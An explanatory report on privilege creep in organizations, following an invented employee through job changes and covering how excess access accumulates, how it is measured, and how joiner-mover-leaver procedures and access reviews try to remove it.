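# Privilege creep and access reviews in organizations, and whether they can serve as a model for AI agents

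## How employees come to hold more access than their jobs need

Privilege creep is the gradual build-up of computer access beyond what a person or program currently needs. In organizations it usually happens without anyone breaking a rule. People gain access when they change jobs, join projects or cover for colleagues, and they keep most of what they had before. Lanterman (2023), who also uses the name access creep, describes how this can happen when someone changes jobs. The extra access is a risk because its holder can misuse it or make a damaging mistake with it, and because an intruder who takes over the account gets all of it.

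Organizations try to contain excess access with two routines, one triggered by staff changes and the other run on a schedule. Both were developed for human employees. AI agents are programs built on a language model that choose and take actions in other systems to complete a task. Whether the same routines would work for them depends a good deal on why people accumulate access.

### One career, from hire to second job change

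Ruth, an invented employee, joins a manufacturer as a clerk in accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers. On her first day, the IT department sets up her accounts. Kern's dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), defines an account as the representation of a user within a specific application, so Ruth has one for email and another for the accounting software, among others. Kern, Baumer and colleagues analysed the records of a financial company with 7,344 users in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies* (2023) and counted 219,300 accounts in 662 applications, about 30 per user.

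Ruth's permissions determine what she can do with an account. A permission, also called an entitlement or authorization, is a right to do one thing in one system, such as reading a database. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) distinguished permission to read from permission to write. They also set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

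The IT department at Ruth's company gives her a role, a named bundle of permissions for everyone who does a certain job, because nobody wants to pick her permissions one at a time. The financial company that Kern and colleagues studied had 290,916 permissions to choose from. Roles save labour but lose some precision. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls them a compromise that organizations made because people could not feasibly fit access to each task. A role covers what the job might require over a year, and on any given day Ruth uses a fraction of it.

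When no role fits a new or transferred employee, someone may request a copy of the access held by whoever in the department has the most. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes this practice as common, drawing on visits to retail and investment banks and three weeks inside one investment bank's security group. The manager knows that the colleague can do the work but not which permissions it requires, and copying all of them avoids having to find out. The copy includes whatever the colleague kept from earlier jobs, so a new hire can start with permissions that someone else accumulated over fifteen years.

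Half a year in, Ruth spends three months helping to move old invoices into a new archive. She needs a few thousand files but gets access to the whole archive because, as Schneier (2009) observes in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, handing over an entire file cabinet is much easier than picking out particular files. She keeps this access when the project ends. Like her other permissions, it is standing access, which stays in force until someone removes it, and the archive software cannot detect that the project has ended.

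Temporary access without an end date lasts until someone remembers to remove it. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at five universities and non-profit organizations. One network administrator disliked granting exceptions partly because it was hard to remember afterwards that they existed. Another entered temporary staff with start and end dates so that the system removed them automatically. *Access control*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends doing the same for permissions, particularly when somebody changes role temporarily.

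After two years Ruth moves to purchasing, where she sets up new suppliers and enters their bank details. Her new manager requests the purchasing role on her first day because she can't work without it. Nobody asks to have her old role removed, and there is a reason to wait, because for some weeks she still answers questions about unpaid invoices and closes a few herself. Kern and colleagues heard of this pattern in one of their six interviews with practitioners. Staff who changed departments often kept doing tasks for the old one, and the company withdrew permissions that it knew to be outdated only after a transition period. Removing the old access thus becomes a separate task, weeks after the new access is granted, and nobody is waiting for it to be done.

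The people who could remove an employee's access often don't know when they should. Bauer and colleagues distinguish those who decide what access people should have, typically managers or the human resources department, from those who change the settings. Six interviewees who changed settings recalled personnel changes that should have altered someone's access but that no one had told them about. The sample contained no commercial companies, but the banks studied by Sinclair and colleagues had a similar problem. Many bank employees reported to several managers, one per project or function, so it was unclear who should approve their access and who should end it. When there was no credible manager to ask, the IT department tended to grant what people requested and could not track when they no longer needed it.

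Ruth's second job change is a promotion. She returns to finance as a team leader and now approves payments. Because she has kept all her earlier access, she can create a supplier, enter an invoice from that supplier, prepare the payment and approve it. This breaks separation of duties, the rule that no single person may hold two permissions that together allow fraud. No one decided to give Ruth that power, and each grant was reasonable when it was made. Sinclair and colleagues report the term "toxic combination" for such conflicts. In their very similar example, a promoted clerk keeps the right to write cheques in order to help out at busy times, while the new job includes the right to edit and delete cheque records.

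Roles also change. If one buyer in purchasing needs a sales database, the quickest fix is to add it to the purchasing role. Everyone in that role then gets access, including Ruth, who no longer works in purchasing. It is harder to establish how often this happens than how job changes affect access. Sinclair and colleagues suggested that roles might gradually "drift" at a bank that had barely begun to use them. Kern lists wrong modifications, shifts in employees' responsibilities and overly generous grants among the reasons access rules decay after a careful start. The financial company's records show at least that roles outlive their purpose, since 524 of its 2,385 job-related roles had no employee in them.

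Defining narrower roles does not obviously help. Sinclair and colleagues report that one retail bank took two years to define 11,000 roles for nearly 22,000 applications. A team at another firm estimated that the simple roles implied by its existing applications would greatly outnumber its employees.

Finally, Ruth asks for a nightly program that copies payment data into a spreadsheet. It runs under a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege covers programs as well as users. But a service account never changes jobs or resigns, so no personnel record will prompt anyone to review its access.

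### Why the surplus stays

When employees lack a permission they need, their work stops at once and they complain, but an extra permission causes no visible problem. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this difference when they advised designers to refuse access by default, because people quickly notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses access but may not notice, in normal use, one that wrongly allows it. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) make the same point about server settings, where excess access can go unnoticed for months until an attacker finds it.

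When users complain that they can't get into something, the fix often grants more access than they were missing. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many harmful changes to trial and error, in which administrators tried one setting after another until the user could get in. A setting that grants far too much access passes that test as well as the right one does. Shen and colleagues report that 38.1% of the access problems in a study of administrators' forums and mailing lists ended with a fix that granted too much. People who post on forums have probably met harder cases, and some of these fixes opened a server to everybody, which is a different problem from one employee slowly accumulating access.

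Still, Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests that poor information is a large part of the cause. They gave 32 administrators six real problems of this kind. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the software's original error messages and one with messages that included details of the refusal.

Better messages help with granting access but don't prompt anyone to remove it, and administrators have little incentive to do so. An administrator who removes a permission that Ruth turns out to need will hear about it the next morning, while one who leaves ten useless permissions in place will most likely never hear anything. Every company in the interviews by Kern and colleagues put uninterrupted business first, and when in doubt, the teams in charge of access often preferred excess rights to the chance of keeping somebody from working. That preference is understandable, because too little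 access disrupts work immediately, whereas the harm from too much is uncertain, comes later, and falls on the organization more than on the person who failed to remove it.

The excess access is also hard to see. Users at the financial company held an average of about 345 permissions each, not counting duplicates. Organizations also change while someone is trying to review them. Sinclair and colleagues saw one business group of 3,000 people go through 1,000 organizational changes in a few months.

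As a result, an employee's access often reflects their past jobs as well as their current one. IT professionals at the banks joked that they could trace someone's career from their permissions, which rarely shrank after a promotion or transfer. Schneier writes that organizations almost never revoke access they have granted, and that the researcher Eric Johnson could predict how long people had worked at large formal organizations from how much access they had. Johnson also co-wrote the bank study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

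### A model of four job changes

An example with invented numbers shows how fast leftover permissions add up. Everyone in a company needs 10 common permissions, for things like email and the staff directory, plus 30 for their current job, and no two jobs share any of those 30. An employee with no permissions left over from earlier jobs therefore holds 40.

If nobody removes anything, each move adds 30 permissions. After four moves the employee has worked in five jobs and holds 10 + 5 × 30 = 160 permissions. The current job still needs only 40, so 120 of the 160, or 75%, are excessive.

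Now suppose that at each move the company removes half of the permissions the employee still holds from all previous jobs. The first move leaves 15 surplus permissions. At the second, those 15 and the 30 from the job just left make 45, and half of them, 22.5, remain (the fractions are averages over many employees). The table shows the surplus, total holdings and excessive share after each move, and also includes a company that removes 90%.

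| Moves so far | No removal | Removal of half | Removal of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 of 70 (43%) | 15 of 55 (27%) | 3 of 43 (7%) |
| 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 22.5 of 62.5 (36%) | 3.3 of 43.3 (8%) |
| 3 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 26.3 of 66.3 (40%) | 3.3 of 43.3 (8%) |
| 4 | 120 of 160 (75%) | 28.1 of 68.1 (41%) | 3.3 of 43.3 (8%) |

If no one removes old permissions, the surplus grows for as long as people keep moving between jobs, but regular removal makes it level off. If a fraction *k* of old-job permissions survives each move, the surplus approaches 30*k*/(1 − *k*), which is 30 permissions when half survive and 3.3 when a tenth do. Even a careless clean-up therefore limits the surplus, although the limit is high when half survive, at about 43% of all the permissions the person holds.

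Real jobs share some permissions, which lowers these figures. If each new job reuses 15 of the previous job's permissions and needs 15 that the person has never had, four moves without removal give 100 permissions and a 60% surplus. Copied access and forgotten project grants, which the model leaves out, raise the surplus. Field estimates of the surplus also vary widely.

The ceiling depends on the generous assumption that each clean-up covers leftovers from every earlier job. If the company instead checks only the job the employee has just left and removes half of those 30 permissions, the other 15 remain for good, and after four moves 60 of the employee's 100 permissions are surplus. Removing 90% leaves a surplus of 12 out of 52, or 23%, which is about three times the share in the table and keeps rising with every move.

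The joiner-mover-leaver process grants, changes and removes access when someone joins, changes jobs or leaves. *Introduction to identity and access management*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes it as the typical way to manage such changes. It should have ended Ruth's payment permissions soon after she moved to purchasing. An access review, also called recertification, is a periodic check in which a manager or system owner confirms or revokes each permission a person holds, however old it is. A review can catch access that the joiner-mover-leaver process missed, provided the manager can tell which of several hundred permissions Ruth still needs.

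## Measuring how much access is unneeded

A manager reviewing Ruth's several hundred permissions would want to know roughly how many she doesn't need. Published figures for organizations range from about 20% to 99%, largely because they measure different things. Some count permissions nobody has used recently, others count permissions nobody needs, and several count the people or programs that hold too much access.

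### Unused, redundant and excessive permissions

A permission is excessive if the person or program holding it doesn't currently need it, and unused if the holder hasn't exercised it during an observation period. The two overlap, but neither implies the other. Kern gives the example of a back-office employee who submits a balance sheet once a year. The permission goes unused for months, but the employee can't do the job without it. A permission to restart the payment system after a failure might go unused for years and still be essential.

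The opposite case, a permission that is used but not needed, is easier to overlook. Suppose Ruth, now a team leader in finance, still opens the purchasing database every morning to look at suppliers' prices. She uses that permission more than most of her others, but her current job doesn't require it. The table sorts four of her permissions by use and by need.

| | Ruth needs it | Ruth does not need it |
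|---|---|---|
| **Used last month** | Approving payments | Reading suppliers' prices, out of habit |
| **Not used last month** | Closing the accounts at year-end | Opening the old invoice archive |

A permission is redundant when the same person receives it more than once. In Kern's example, an employee can close customer requests through both a customer-support role and an administrator role in the same ticketing system. Removing one copy doesn't change what the employee can do, and the permission may be justified. Redundancy causes trouble when an administrator has to cut off someone's access quickly, for instance after a thief takes over the account, and removes one copy without noticing the other.

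Cleaning up duplicates is therefore different from removing excess access, because removing a true duplicate takes no access away from anyone. Kern and co-authors simulated a clean-up of duplicates on the records of the financial company with 7,344 users. A program proposed changes and automatically rejected a fifth of them, since no experts from the business were available to judge them. Two rounds eliminated 22.39% of the redundant permissions, which made the records simpler.

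### A definition of excess that can be calculated

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) defines the share of access that is excessive using a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with the right answers. It sorts every possible pair of one person and one permission into four cells, according to whether the person holds the permission and whether the organization's security policy entitles them to it. The numbers below come from a fictitious marketing department created for the paper's experiment with students.

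| | Granted | Not granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Person should have it** | 80 (correct) | 0 (missing) |
| **Person should not have it** | 80 (excessive) | 232 (correctly withheld) |

The false discovery rate is the number of excessive permissions divided by the number of granted permissions. In this department it is 80 / (80 + 80), or 50%. The false omission rate is the number of missing permissions divided by the number of permissions not granted, and here it is zero.

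Suppose a manager reviews the 160 granted permissions and revokes 60 of the excessive ones and 5 that people need. Of the 95 that remain, 20 are excessive, so the false discovery rate falls to 21%. The 5 revoked by mistake are now among the 297 permissions not granted, which gives a false omission rate of 1.7%.

The false discovery rate can't be the only test, because a manager could eliminate excessive permissions by revoking everything. Baumer and colleagues therefore add balanced accuracy, the average of the share of needed access that people hold and the share of unneeded access that they lack. In the example, it starts at 87.2%, the average of 100% and 74.4%, and rises to 93.7% after the manager's imperfect review. Revoking everything would lower it to 50%. Under their definition, a review has to lower the false discovery rate without lowering balanced accuracy.

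In a large organization, though, balanced accuracy can be high even when users hold many permissions they don't need. The financial company's 7,344 users and nearly 291,000 permissions form more than 2.1 billion possible pairs, of which users hold about 2.5 million. If 23% of those were excessive, users would have over half a million surplus permissions, but the company would still be withholding more than 99.9% of the access that people shouldn't have. The false discovery rate is more informative here because it leaves out the billions of permissions that nobody would consider granting.

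Filling in the matrix requires knowing which access is needed. Baumer and colleagues could decide this in advance because they had invented the department. Kern points out that a real organization seldom has a security policy structured enough to settle each case, and that if it did, software could correct all the access automatically. Estimates from real organizations therefore rely on someone's judgement or on a proxy for need, such as recent use.

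### What ten experts guessed

Before their experiment, Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in identity and access management to "estimate the ratio of excessive granted access". The average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so most guesses probably lay between about 16% and 29%. Six of the ten were consultants, three managed access in-house at two insurers and a biotechnology firm, and one was an engineer. They had 5 to 19 years of experience.

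This is the only one of the published figures that is a direct estimate of the false discovery rate, and it is the experts' informed guess, not a count. All ten experts worked in Germany, and the researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. The standard deviation measures how much the experts disagreed, not how far they might all be from the truth. People in one profession may share a rule of thumb, and consultants may see an unusual number of companies whose access is in a bad state. Two of the four authors worked at Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment, but that is a weak reason to doubt what the interviewees said.

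The model of job changes in the previous section offers a rough check. For the surplus to level off at 22.8% of a person's permissions, the company would have to remove about 72% of all old-job permissions at every move, yet by most accounts organizations rarely remove access. But many employees have never changed jobs within their company, and real jobs share permissions, so the average could be that low even if companies removed much less. An average of 10% or 40% would also be unsurprising.

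### Where the 1% and the 99.8% come from

Usage statistics suggest that much more access is unneeded. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis in which identities, meaning accounts that let a person or program act in a cloud service, used only 1% of their permissions. The number comes from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments across Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023).

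Microsoft has published similar figures before and since. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on assessments at over 150 organizations, found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share of permissions in use at 2%.

The change from 1% to 2% is not good evidence of improvement, because Microsoft's wording leaves unclear what the percentage measures. The 2024 report refers to 51,000 permissions granted to 209 million identities. Since there are far fewer permissions than identities, the 51,000 must be kinds of permission, such as "delete a database", and not individual grants. Read literally, 2% then means that all identities together used about 1,000 of these kinds. The wording could also mean that a typical identity used 2% of its own permissions.

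Accounts with unlimited access also lower such figures. Microsoft's *How do cloud permission risks impact your organization?*, a summary of the 2023 findings, classed more than half of identities as "super admins" and more than 60% as inactive. In 2024 Microsoft again found that over half of cloud identities had access to all permissions and resources.

In a hypothetical organization with two accounts, an administrator holds all 40,000 permissions that a cloud platform offers and uses 300 of them, while a clerk holds 50 and uses 40. Together they use 340 of 40,050 permissions, or 0.8%, even though the clerk uses 80% of their own. Adding a second administrator account that nobody uses would halve the combined figure.

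So the 1% mostly reflects a habit of giving cloud accounts full access. That is a serious problem in itself, because an account that can do anything and has done nothing for months very likely has more access than it needs. But the figure doesn't apply to an office employee like Ruth, whose access built up one job at a time. The 2024 figures also cover customers of Microsoft's Entra Permissions Management, a product for managing such permissions, so the sample wasn't random and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the gap it was measuring.

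Parkinson and colleagues also report, citing a 2022 study of workflow security by Koishybayev and colleagues, that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a workflow is a script that it runs automatically, for example to test each change. The 99.8% is a share of workflows, so it doesn't measure how much surplus access each one had. If every user at the financial company held exactly one excessive permission among an average of 345, 100% of users would be over-privileged and the false discovery rate would be 0.3%.

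### What usage logs leave out

Inside a single organization, usage is more helpful. An administrator can compare the permissions people hold with an access log, which records each use of a permission, and list those that nobody has used in the past year. Kern considers this a good way to find large numbers of leftover permissions that other checks have missed. The listed permissions are only candidates for removal, since some will be rarely used but necessary. The period matters a great deal, because a 90-day log has only about a one-in-four chance of including a task that somebody does once a year.

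A longer log doesn't help identify excessive permissions that people use. Ruth looks at suppliers' prices every morning, so that permission will stay off the list of unused permissions for as long as she keeps doing so. The same would be true of a permission that an employee regularly used to steal data. Logs of refused requests can point to missing permissions, but a refusal shows only that someone wanted access, and the system may have been right to refuse.

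Many organizations can't assemble complete logs. One approach is to have every application ask a central service for permission each time a user does something. The service would then have a full record, but it would have to answer almost instantly, in some applications for every button click, and most applications can't delegate their access decisions to an outside service. The alternative is to collect logs from each application separately. Operating systems and databases often keep detailed logs, while business applications tend to record less because their makers have other priorities. If an application keeps no log, its permissions will look unused however often people use them, unless the analyst knows the log is missing.

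A log detailed enough to show which permissions Ruth needs also shows what she did all day and when. Kern notes that privacy laws and employee representatives may restrict such monitoring, and that an organization may have to limit it to the most sensitive places, such as administrators' accounts or a banking system. Those are sensible places to look first, but the results won't represent the whole workforce.

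### Evidence from past changes

Kern and co-authors instead propose using change histories, which they call transaction logs. A change history records when someone joined, moved to another department, or gained or lost a role. It doesn't show what people did with their access, but it is usually easier to obtain than records that do. Companies that manage access centrally tend to have one already, because auditors want to know when and how an employee received a right.

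If an analyst compares Ruth's current access with her colleagues' and all of them have kept old permissions, hers will look normal. The history of access changes partly solves this problem because it shows what each of them received on arrival, before permissions accumulated. It also contains the permissions that managers revoked in past access reviews. These are fairly reliable examples of excess, since reviewers who are unsure tend to leave access in place. There are fewer revocations than grants, but Kern and co-authors expect revocations to be right more often.

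Job moves provide another kind of evidence. When people change departments, some of their roles usually change soon afterwards, and software can search thousands of moves for role changes that often follow a particular move. It might find that people who go from accounts payable to purchasing lose the role for entering invoices. If Ruth made that move and still has the role, her access is worth checking.

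The researchers tried this at a large pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities, 13,801 roles and 420,387 permissions. They gathered the changes surrounding job moves and ran Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding events that tend to occur together. They then selected 20 rules with a confidence of at least 0.95, meaning the expected change followed in at least 95% of past cases that met the rule's conditions. They found 1,157 current role assignments that broke these rules, about one for every 31 identities.

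The company's experts reviewed a selection of the assignments and confirmed that it included likely cases of excess access. They did not determine how many of the 1,157 were truly excessive, because investigating them all would have taken too much effort, so the method's accuracy is unknown. Checking a random sample of 100 would have given the excessive share to within about ten percentage points. Even that would not have produced a false discovery rate for the company, since 20 rules can't cover all the ways people come to hold too much access.

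This method also has trouble finding some kinds of excess access, because the history doesn't show attributes that stay the same during a move. Kern and co-authors describe a network permission meant for external staff in the IT department. If the people who received it were already external when they moved to IT, the records show only the change of department, so the software learns that the permission is for IT staff but not that they must be external.

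A bigger difficulty is that the rules describe what the company usually does, which may be wrong. If almost everyone who leaves accounts payable keeps the invoice role, the change history won't produce a rule for removing it. Change histories therefore work best in organizations that usually remove old access but sometimes forget. If an organization rarely removes access, a usage log is more likely to reveal what is left over, provided people have stopped using it.

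### Surveys by companies that sell access tools

Vendor surveys are another common source. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reported that half of enterprise staff hold excessive privileges to critical applications. The figure comes from a survey of 1,000 chief information officers and chief information security officers by CloudEagle.ai, which sells software for managing access. The survey's recommendations included more just-in-time access, which expires automatically after a limited period, and continuous reviews that use machine learning.

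The executives surveyed were in a poor position to know how much access their employees had, because, according to the same survey, 60% of the AI tools and online applications in use were outside the IT department's oversight. "Half of staff" is also a share of people, just as the GitHub figure is a share of workflows. It would be the same whether those employees had one surplus permission each or hundreds.

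Such numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. TechRadar's article first gives 48% as the share of former staff who retain their credentials months after leaving, but later as the share of surveyed leaders who admitted that former staff still had access. A company that forgot to close one account among a thousand leavers would count towards the second figure but add almost nothing to the first.

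Executives are more reliable sources on their own company's policies. They should know, for example, whether it has adopted just-in-time access throughout, which only 15% of organizations in the survey reported doing. Respondents may still overstate adoption or interpret the term differently, but they don't have to guess what thousands of employees can do.

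## Changing access when people join, move and leave

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the most detailed official account of the joiner-mover-leaver process. It treats transfers and departures separately and lets each organization set most of the time limits. The catalogue dates from 2020, and the changes NIST listed for an August 2025 release did not affect the rules on accounts, transfers or departures.

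### Joining

When Ruth accepts her first job, the human resources department enters her job title, department, manager and start date in a personnel record. Software reads the record, creates her accounts and gives her the common permissions plus the role for accounts payable clerks. Organizations that follow NIST guidance also screen new staff and have them sign access agreements before giving them access.

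A company can grant the starting role automatically or wait for someone to approve it. The five companies Kern and colleagues interviewed all automated basic access, using a person's position in the organization or other personnel data. Ruth can then work on her first day, and nobody has to copy a colleague's access for her. But any mistake in the role also reaches every new clerk, which is a reason to keep the automatic part small and have someone approve sensitive additions. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2020), which explains security rules for the North American power grid, recommends that, where possible, one person authorize access and another set it up.

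### Moving

Under NIST's transfer rule (PS-5), the organization confirms which permissions the person still needs, changes their access to match the new duties and notifies the staff concerned. When Ruth moves to purchasing, someone lists her permissions and compares them with those of the purchasing role. She keeps the ones her new job requires, gets any that are missing and loses the rest, except for a few she keeps during a handover period.

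The list has to cover all her access. Comparing the accounts payable role with the purchasing role would miss the old invoice archive, because she got access to it through a project and neither role includes it. In the model of four job changes, surplus access grew with every move when the company checked only the job the employee had just left.

Two Texas universities that apply PS-5 differ on who should decide what access a transferred employee still needs. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* has the hiring manager request new access and the former manager end whatever is no longer needed. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns the decision to the system owner, the former manager "and/or" the new manager. This lets whoever knows most decide, but each of the three can assume that another has done it. The Corpus Christi policy is clearer, but it relies on the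 former manager, who has little to gain from the task and may still want the employee's help.

A company can avoid relying on the former manager's memory by removing old access by default, so that the manager has to ask for anything Ruth should keep. The company can decide separately how much of this to automate. Kern and colleagues distinguish software that tells a responsible person about a problem, software that recommends a change for that person to accept or reject, and software that makes the change itself. They would fully automate changes only for access that needs no human approval, for instance because it isn't very sensitive, and only as trust in the recommendations grows.

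That caution makes more sense for granting access than for removing it, since people quickly report a missing permission. If removal needs approval and the approver never answers, Ruth keeps her old access indefinitely. Automatic removal is riskier where a short interruption would do serious harm, such as in a hospital or a power station's control room.

Deadlines for transfers also differ in when they begin. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, allows 24 hours to start the transfer actions and notify the people in charge of access, according to Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*. The power-grid standard, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.2*, requires removal by the end of the next calendar day after the operator determines that the person no longer needs the access. This leaves room for a handover, but it also lets an operator put off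 the decision for a year without missing the deadline. FedRAMP's deadline is harder to avoid, although it applies only to starting the work, not finishing it.

The company can reduce both problems by deciding on the day of the move when the handover will end. NIST doesn't specify how long it should last. A week may be too short to finish anything, and managers will probably extend a period that is too short without much thought. A longer handover means Ruth keeps access for both jobs for longer. In finance, a month is a reasonable starting point because it includes one month-end. If her old team still needs her after that, its manager can request an extension with a new end date.

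### Ruth's transfer, permission by permission

Suppose Ruth had moved on 1 June, with a one-month handover, and her company had followed this procedure. The table simplifies her access to ten permissions or small groups of permissions.

| Permission | Decision on 1 June | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email and staff directory | Kept | Every employee has them |
| Reading supplier records | Kept | Both jobs require it |
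| Reading suppliers' prices | Added | Purchasing work |
| Creating purchase orders | Added | Purchasing work |
| Setting up suppliers and their bank details | Added | Purchasing work |
| Entering invoices | Removed | Conflicts with setting up suppliers |
| Preparing payments | Removed | Conflicts with setting up suppliers |
| Opening the old invoice archive | Removed | The project has ended |
| Reading unpaid invoices | Kept until 30 June | Former colleagues still ask about them |
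| Closing invoices | Kept until 30 June | Ruth has a few cases to finish |

Closing an invoice here only marks a finished case as finished and releases no money. Both handover permissions come from the accounts payable role, which also includes the right to enter invoices and prepare payments. The administrator therefore has to remove Ruth from the role and grant her the two permissions separately. Leaving her in the role for another month would be less work, but she could still enter invoices and prepare payments.

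If the company removes none of her access, Ruth can set up a fictitious supplier with a bank account she controls, create an order, enter a matching invoice and prepare the payment. A team leader still has to approve the payment, but will see only a registered supplier with a matching order and invoice.

Whether an automatic check catches this depends on how the company has written its rules. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, describes two kinds of rule. The simpler kind makes two permissions or roles mutually exclusive. If the company has such a rule for setting up suppliers and entering invoices, the check flags Ruth's transfer at once.

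The other form lists the permissions needed for a critical task and sets the smallest number of people who may together hold them all. Suppose the company lists setting up a supplier, entering an invoice, preparing a payment and approving it. If the minimum is two, no one person may hold all four permissions. Ruth keeps her old permissions when she moves to purchasing, which gives her three, so the check fails only when her promotion adds the fourth. If the minimum is three, no two people may hold all four between them. Ruth and her former team leader do as soon as she moves to purchasing, so the check fails then.

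The company should run the test before it adds the new permissions, and include the permissions Ruth keeps for the handover. The test also has to look across applications, because conflicts can span several systems, as NIST points out. Ruth might set up suppliers in the purchasing database and enter invoices in the accounting software, and neither system's records alone would show a problem. The General Services Administration's *Identity Lifecycle Management Playbook* (2022), which is guidance for US federal agencies, therefore places this analysis at the step where an agency links all of a person's accounts to one record.

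Sometimes the handover requires a conflicting permission, for instance because nobody else can yet enter invoices from a difficult supplier. The company can then delay Ruth's right to set up suppliers, or have a second person approve every supplier she adds that month. Delaying the right is safer, but her new manager will like it less.

### Leaving

When Ruth eventually leaves the company, she needs none of her access. Nobody has to compare roles, but the company has to find everything she could use and close it off in a sensible order:

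1. **Disable her sign-in.** This blocks every application that relies on the company's central login. The power-grid standard allows 24 hours after a termination for removing remote access and unescorted physical access, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.1*. It doesn't require the operator to delete all of the person's rights in that time.

2. **End her live sessions.** Someone who is already signed in may be able to carry on working. NIST notes that in some systems a revocation takes effect only when the person next opens a file or tries to reach it, and advises organizations to find another way to cut off access where they need to do so immediately.

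3. **Remove her accounts in each application.** Some applications keep their own passwords, which still work after the central login stops. NERC allows 30 days for accounts on individual devices in the power grid, because a person without remote or physical access shouldn't be able to reach them. That reasoning doesn't hold for an online application that Ruth can open from home. Disabling an account before deleting it is usually safer, since deletion can leave gaps in event logs or stop a system service that uses the account.

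4. **Change shared passwords and keys.** If Ruth knows the password to an account that her whole team uses, disabling her own accounts doesn't help. NERC sets a normal limit of 30 days and treats these passwords separately so that staff turnover doesn't force constant changes on substation equipment. Operators can wait longer if a change requires a restart during extreme heat or cold. The same 30 days apply when a transferred employee no longer needs a shared account, which is easy to forget because the person still works there.

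5. **Give her service accounts a new owner.** Ruth's nightly program still copies payment data after she has gone. If the company disables its account, her colleagues lose their spreadsheet, and if it leaves the account alone, nobody is responsible for it. The new owner should confirm that the program is still useful, reduce its access if possible and change any password or key that Ruth knew.

Timing matters most when a company dismisses someone. NIST suggests that organizations consider disabling an employee's accounts before telling them about the dismissal. The power-grid rules don't set a limit such as one hour because, according to NERC, organizations generally can't determine the moment of termination that precisely. The drafters preferred that organizations revoke access as they take the first steps to terminate someone. They also saw a risk that employees would react with hostility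 to being reassigned against their will, so these transfers may deserve some of the same urgency.

The personnel status in GSA's model record can show that someone is on long leave, so software could suspend their access automatically. An unused account is a good target for an intruder because its owner won't notice anything odd. But an employee on parental leave may need payslips or benefit forms, and some people agree to answer occasional questions. For leave of more than a few weeks, a sensible compromise is to suspend access to work applications and leave personnel services open. Suspension is better than deletion because the employee will probably need most of the access again, though someone should check that the job hasn't changed in the meantime.

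### Why moves are harder than departures

When someone leaves an organization, all their access should end on a known date. Anyone can check that it did by comparing a list of former employees with a list of active accounts. There is no such test for a transfer, because Ruth should still have many permissions afterwards and the checker has to know which ones.

A person who moves also stays at the company. Ruth's old colleagues know where she sits, and asking her to close an invoice is quicker than learning how to do it. Her need for the old access declines over several weeks, and no event in the personnel system marks its end. The company guesses the end date in the table in advance, and the guess may be wrong by a month in either direction. Setting a date is still better than waiting for someone to notice that the questions about invoices have stopped.

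People's need for access often changes without a transfer. Ruth might hand over one group of suppliers to a colleague and keep her title, department and manager. NIST requires organizations to notify account managers when a person's use of a system or need for information changes, as well as when the person transfers. But somebody has to notice the change and report it, and a manager who has just rearranged the team's work is unlikely to think of account settings.

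Procedures can also stop treating moves as a separate stage. GSA's *Modernize your identity management process through ILM* (2022) describes managing digital identities as the joiner-mover-leaver process. GSA's 2024 revision of the playbook replaced those stages with creation, provisioning and deactivation. Agencies still have to enforce least privilege when someone changes roles, but that is now one task within provisioning, alongside creating accounts and reviewing access.

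### Personnel records and contractors

An automatic process can only be as accurate as the records that trigger it. In Groll's example, a hospital intern whose record wrongly contains the job title "Nurse" could get access to critical patient records. If nobody records an employee's transfer, nothing prompts the software to remove their old access.

Mistakes of this kind also discourage people from using automation. In the interviews by Kern and colleagues, wrong personnel data sometimes led to wrong access, and sometimes staff made no changes because they didn't trust the data. While an organization corrects unreliable records, it may do better to have software recommend removing access rather than remove it automatically. The process still misses any application that a department has set up without telling the central IT team.

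Human resources departments also keep records for their own purposes. Payroll may only need a transfer to be entered by the end of the month, but the process for changing access needs that record on the day of the transfer. The last day of paid employment can also fall weeks after the last day of work, if someone has holiday left to take. A company that waits until the last paid day to remove access leaves the account open for those weeks, so it should record both dates.

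Contractors are a bigger gap, because they often have no personnel record with the company whose systems they use. Kern and colleagues explain that some companies manage more digital identities than employees because they also manage access for outsiders such as contractors and suppliers. A banking group in the interviews had about 5,000 employees and 10,000 identities, and a pharmaceutical company had about 15,000 employees and 30,000 identities.

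When a contractor's employee resigns or moves to another client, the original client may hear about it late or never. NIST calls for organizations to require outside providers to report such changes within a set period, and to monitor whether they comply. This requirement is worth putting in a contract, but the provider has no strong reason to remember to report them, since the open account is in someone else's system.

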